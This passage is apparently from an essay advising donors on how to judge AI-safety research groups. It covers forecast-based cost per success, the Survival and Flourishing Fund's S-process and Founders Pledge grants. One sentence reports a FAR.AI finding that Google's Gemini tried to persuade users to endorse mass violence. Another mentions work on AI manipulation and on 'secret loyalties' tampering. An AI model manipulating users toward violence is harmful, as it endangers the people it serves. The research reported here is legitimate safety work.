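| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46%, 49% | $20 million |
| Forethought | Two official documents act on its research | $2.9 million | 12%, 21% | $32 million |

A government policy based on a Forethought paper could easily matter more than 60 times as much as two adopted projects from a training camp, or it could matter less, and the forecasts don't help a donor decide which.

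The cost per expected success also depends on how many official documents FutureSearch required for a success. If official citations arrive independently, a 12% chance of at least two implies a chance of about 45% of at least one, and 21% implies about 57%. Requiring only one document would therefore have lowered Forethought's cost per expected success from $32 million to about $23 million for the same research.

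In explaining the forecast, FutureSearch names the strict definition of success as the main obstacle. Official bodies rarely give formal credit to outside research. Forethought could privately persuade an AI company to adopt a safeguard and still not meet the definition. The coups paper appeared too early to count, however many governments cite it.

A donor can still combine the forecast with a break-even value. At $100 million per basis point, a gift of $2.9 million has to lower existential risk by 0.029 basis points to break even. If Forethought affected risk only through official citations, each success would have to lower it by about 0.32 basis points, or 1 in 31,000. A donor would still have to guess whether two governments acting on a Forethought paper would lower the risk that much, but that is easier to discuss than the effect of a research budget. Private advice also helps, so each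 success can lower the risk by less than this and the gift will still break even.

The donor can partly check the forecasts at the end of 2028. Together they imply about six successes among the 18 groups if the donor gives nothing, and eight or nine if the donor funds every request in full. Only one or two successes would suggest the forecaster was much too optimistic. But luck could easily change the total by two, so the count won't show whether the money made as much difference as FutureSearch expected.

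The research behind a forecast may be as useful as the forecast. FutureSearch found that Timaeus, whose proposal dated from mid-2024, had since merged into a large new non-profit and was no longer short of money in the same way. A donor who had read only the proposal could have given money to fill a gap that no longer existed. However, FutureSearch cautions that its forecaster gives too little attention to warning signs that barely affect the chance of success, so donors need to look for those themselves.

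### Comparing groups without measuring impact

Some funders compare the value of the next dollar at different groups without estimating its effect on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, does this with a method called the S-process. Evaluators called recommenders state how valuable money would be to each applicant and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more.

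Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar given to group A is worth twice the first dollar given to group B. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million for A and $2 million for B. With $600,000 to allocate, the recommender gives the first $500,000 to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. The recommender then gives $20,000 of the remaining $100,000 to A and $80,000 to B, so that the next dollar is worth the same at both groups. Choosing this split requires knowing how the groups compare, but not how many basis points either would remove.

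Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, by stating how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that then goes round the recommenders in turn, allocating money according to each one's stated values. The resulting list of grants doesn't show whether any grant is better than bednets, because nobody made that comparison.

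The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from a round with twelve recommenders. Forethought's share was $103,000, or 0.3%. Recommenders in the S-process judge how much good additional money would do, and Forethought was raising millions from other donors, so the small share may not reflect a low opinion of the group, which Longview and Coefficient both recommend.

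The Survival and Flourishing Fund then calculated how its recommenders would have allocated a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that Forethought would have received $80,000 of an extra $5 million, or 1.6%, about five times its share of the original money. It would have received $170,000 of an extra $15 million. The fund published these figures for donors deciding where to give next, and they are more relevant to that decision than the original grant.

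A donor should also look at who recommended each grant. The recommenders were split into a main track and two smaller ones, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the three people on the freedom track and none from the fairness track. Forethought's grant was much smaller but included money from all three tracks. One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to secure a large grant, so its size doesn't necessarily show broad agreement.

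The numbers behind the grants are still judgements, and recommenders make them quickly. Zvi, who was on the freedom track, worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He also gave low priority to groups that develop talent, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. A low value from him could therefore mean that he expected someone else to fund the group. The fund's published table lists amounts without reasons, so outsiders can't tell when this is the case.

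Lightcone Commons, a new platform built on the S-process, offers a similar service to other donors. They can defer to its evaluators, share the cost of a project and leave at any time, without committing money in advance. Its first round of grants is already decided.

Other funders justify grants by describing a specific gap. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants, worth about $1.2 million in total, without an impact figure. One grant gave Apart Research $200,000 to measure how well AI models manipulate people, so that the EU's AI Office would have the results before it gained new enforcement powers in August 2026. A donor can ask whether Apart finished in time and whether the Office used its work.

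Founders Pledge also cites an earlier result by another grantee, FAR.AI, which showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and reduced this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points. A donor could confirm this, but not whether Google would soon have found the problem itself.

Forethought's plans for 2026 allow similar checks. It intended to work with AI companies to add protections against secret loyalties and similar tampering to their security frameworks, and to hand over its work on weaknesses in military command structures to better-placed organisations. The year is nearly over, so a donor can ask which companies added these protections and who took on the military work.

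### What a group without a figure should still supply

Balsa Research's fundraising letter, which Zvi reprinted, shows how much a very small group can disclose. With $250,000, Balsa could continue much as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000, it could grow as much as it considers realistic in a year. Balsa lists the cost of each new post, such as $150,000 for a national security analyst. It also admits that it spent about $60,000 on two teams of academics who have produced no meaningful results so far, and that it waited too long to hire somebody in Washington.

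Forethought's funding page lists likely causes of failure, such as overlooking an important consideration or having good ideas that nobody acts on. This is useful, but it only covers what might go wrong in future, and donors also need to know which past projects failed. Serhat asked Forethought what independently verifiable outcomes would show that its research was working, and what findings would convince it that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Any research group should be able to answer both questions without estimating its effect on existential risk.

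A group that publishes no impact figure should still give serious donors:

- **Its budget at two or more funding levels**, with the posts and projects that each would pay for.
- **Its position without the gift**, including how long its money will last and which other funders are considering it.
- **The people who would have to act** on its next major pieces of research, and the date by which they would need the results.
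- **A few forecasts of its own**, each with a probability, a deadline and a clear test of success. At least one should compare the chance with and without the extra money.
- **A contact for each claimed success** who can say what would have happened otherwise, and the names of others who contributed.
- **A complete list of past projects with rough costs**, including those that influenced nobody.
- **The basis of each endorsement**: what the endorser read, whom they consulted, whether they gave money and any ties they have to the group.
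- **The assumptions that matter most**, and what evidence would make the group abandon a line of work.
- **The main ways its research could do harm**, and how it decides what to leave unpublished.
- **Whether it has made an impact estimate**, and its reason for not making or not sharing one.
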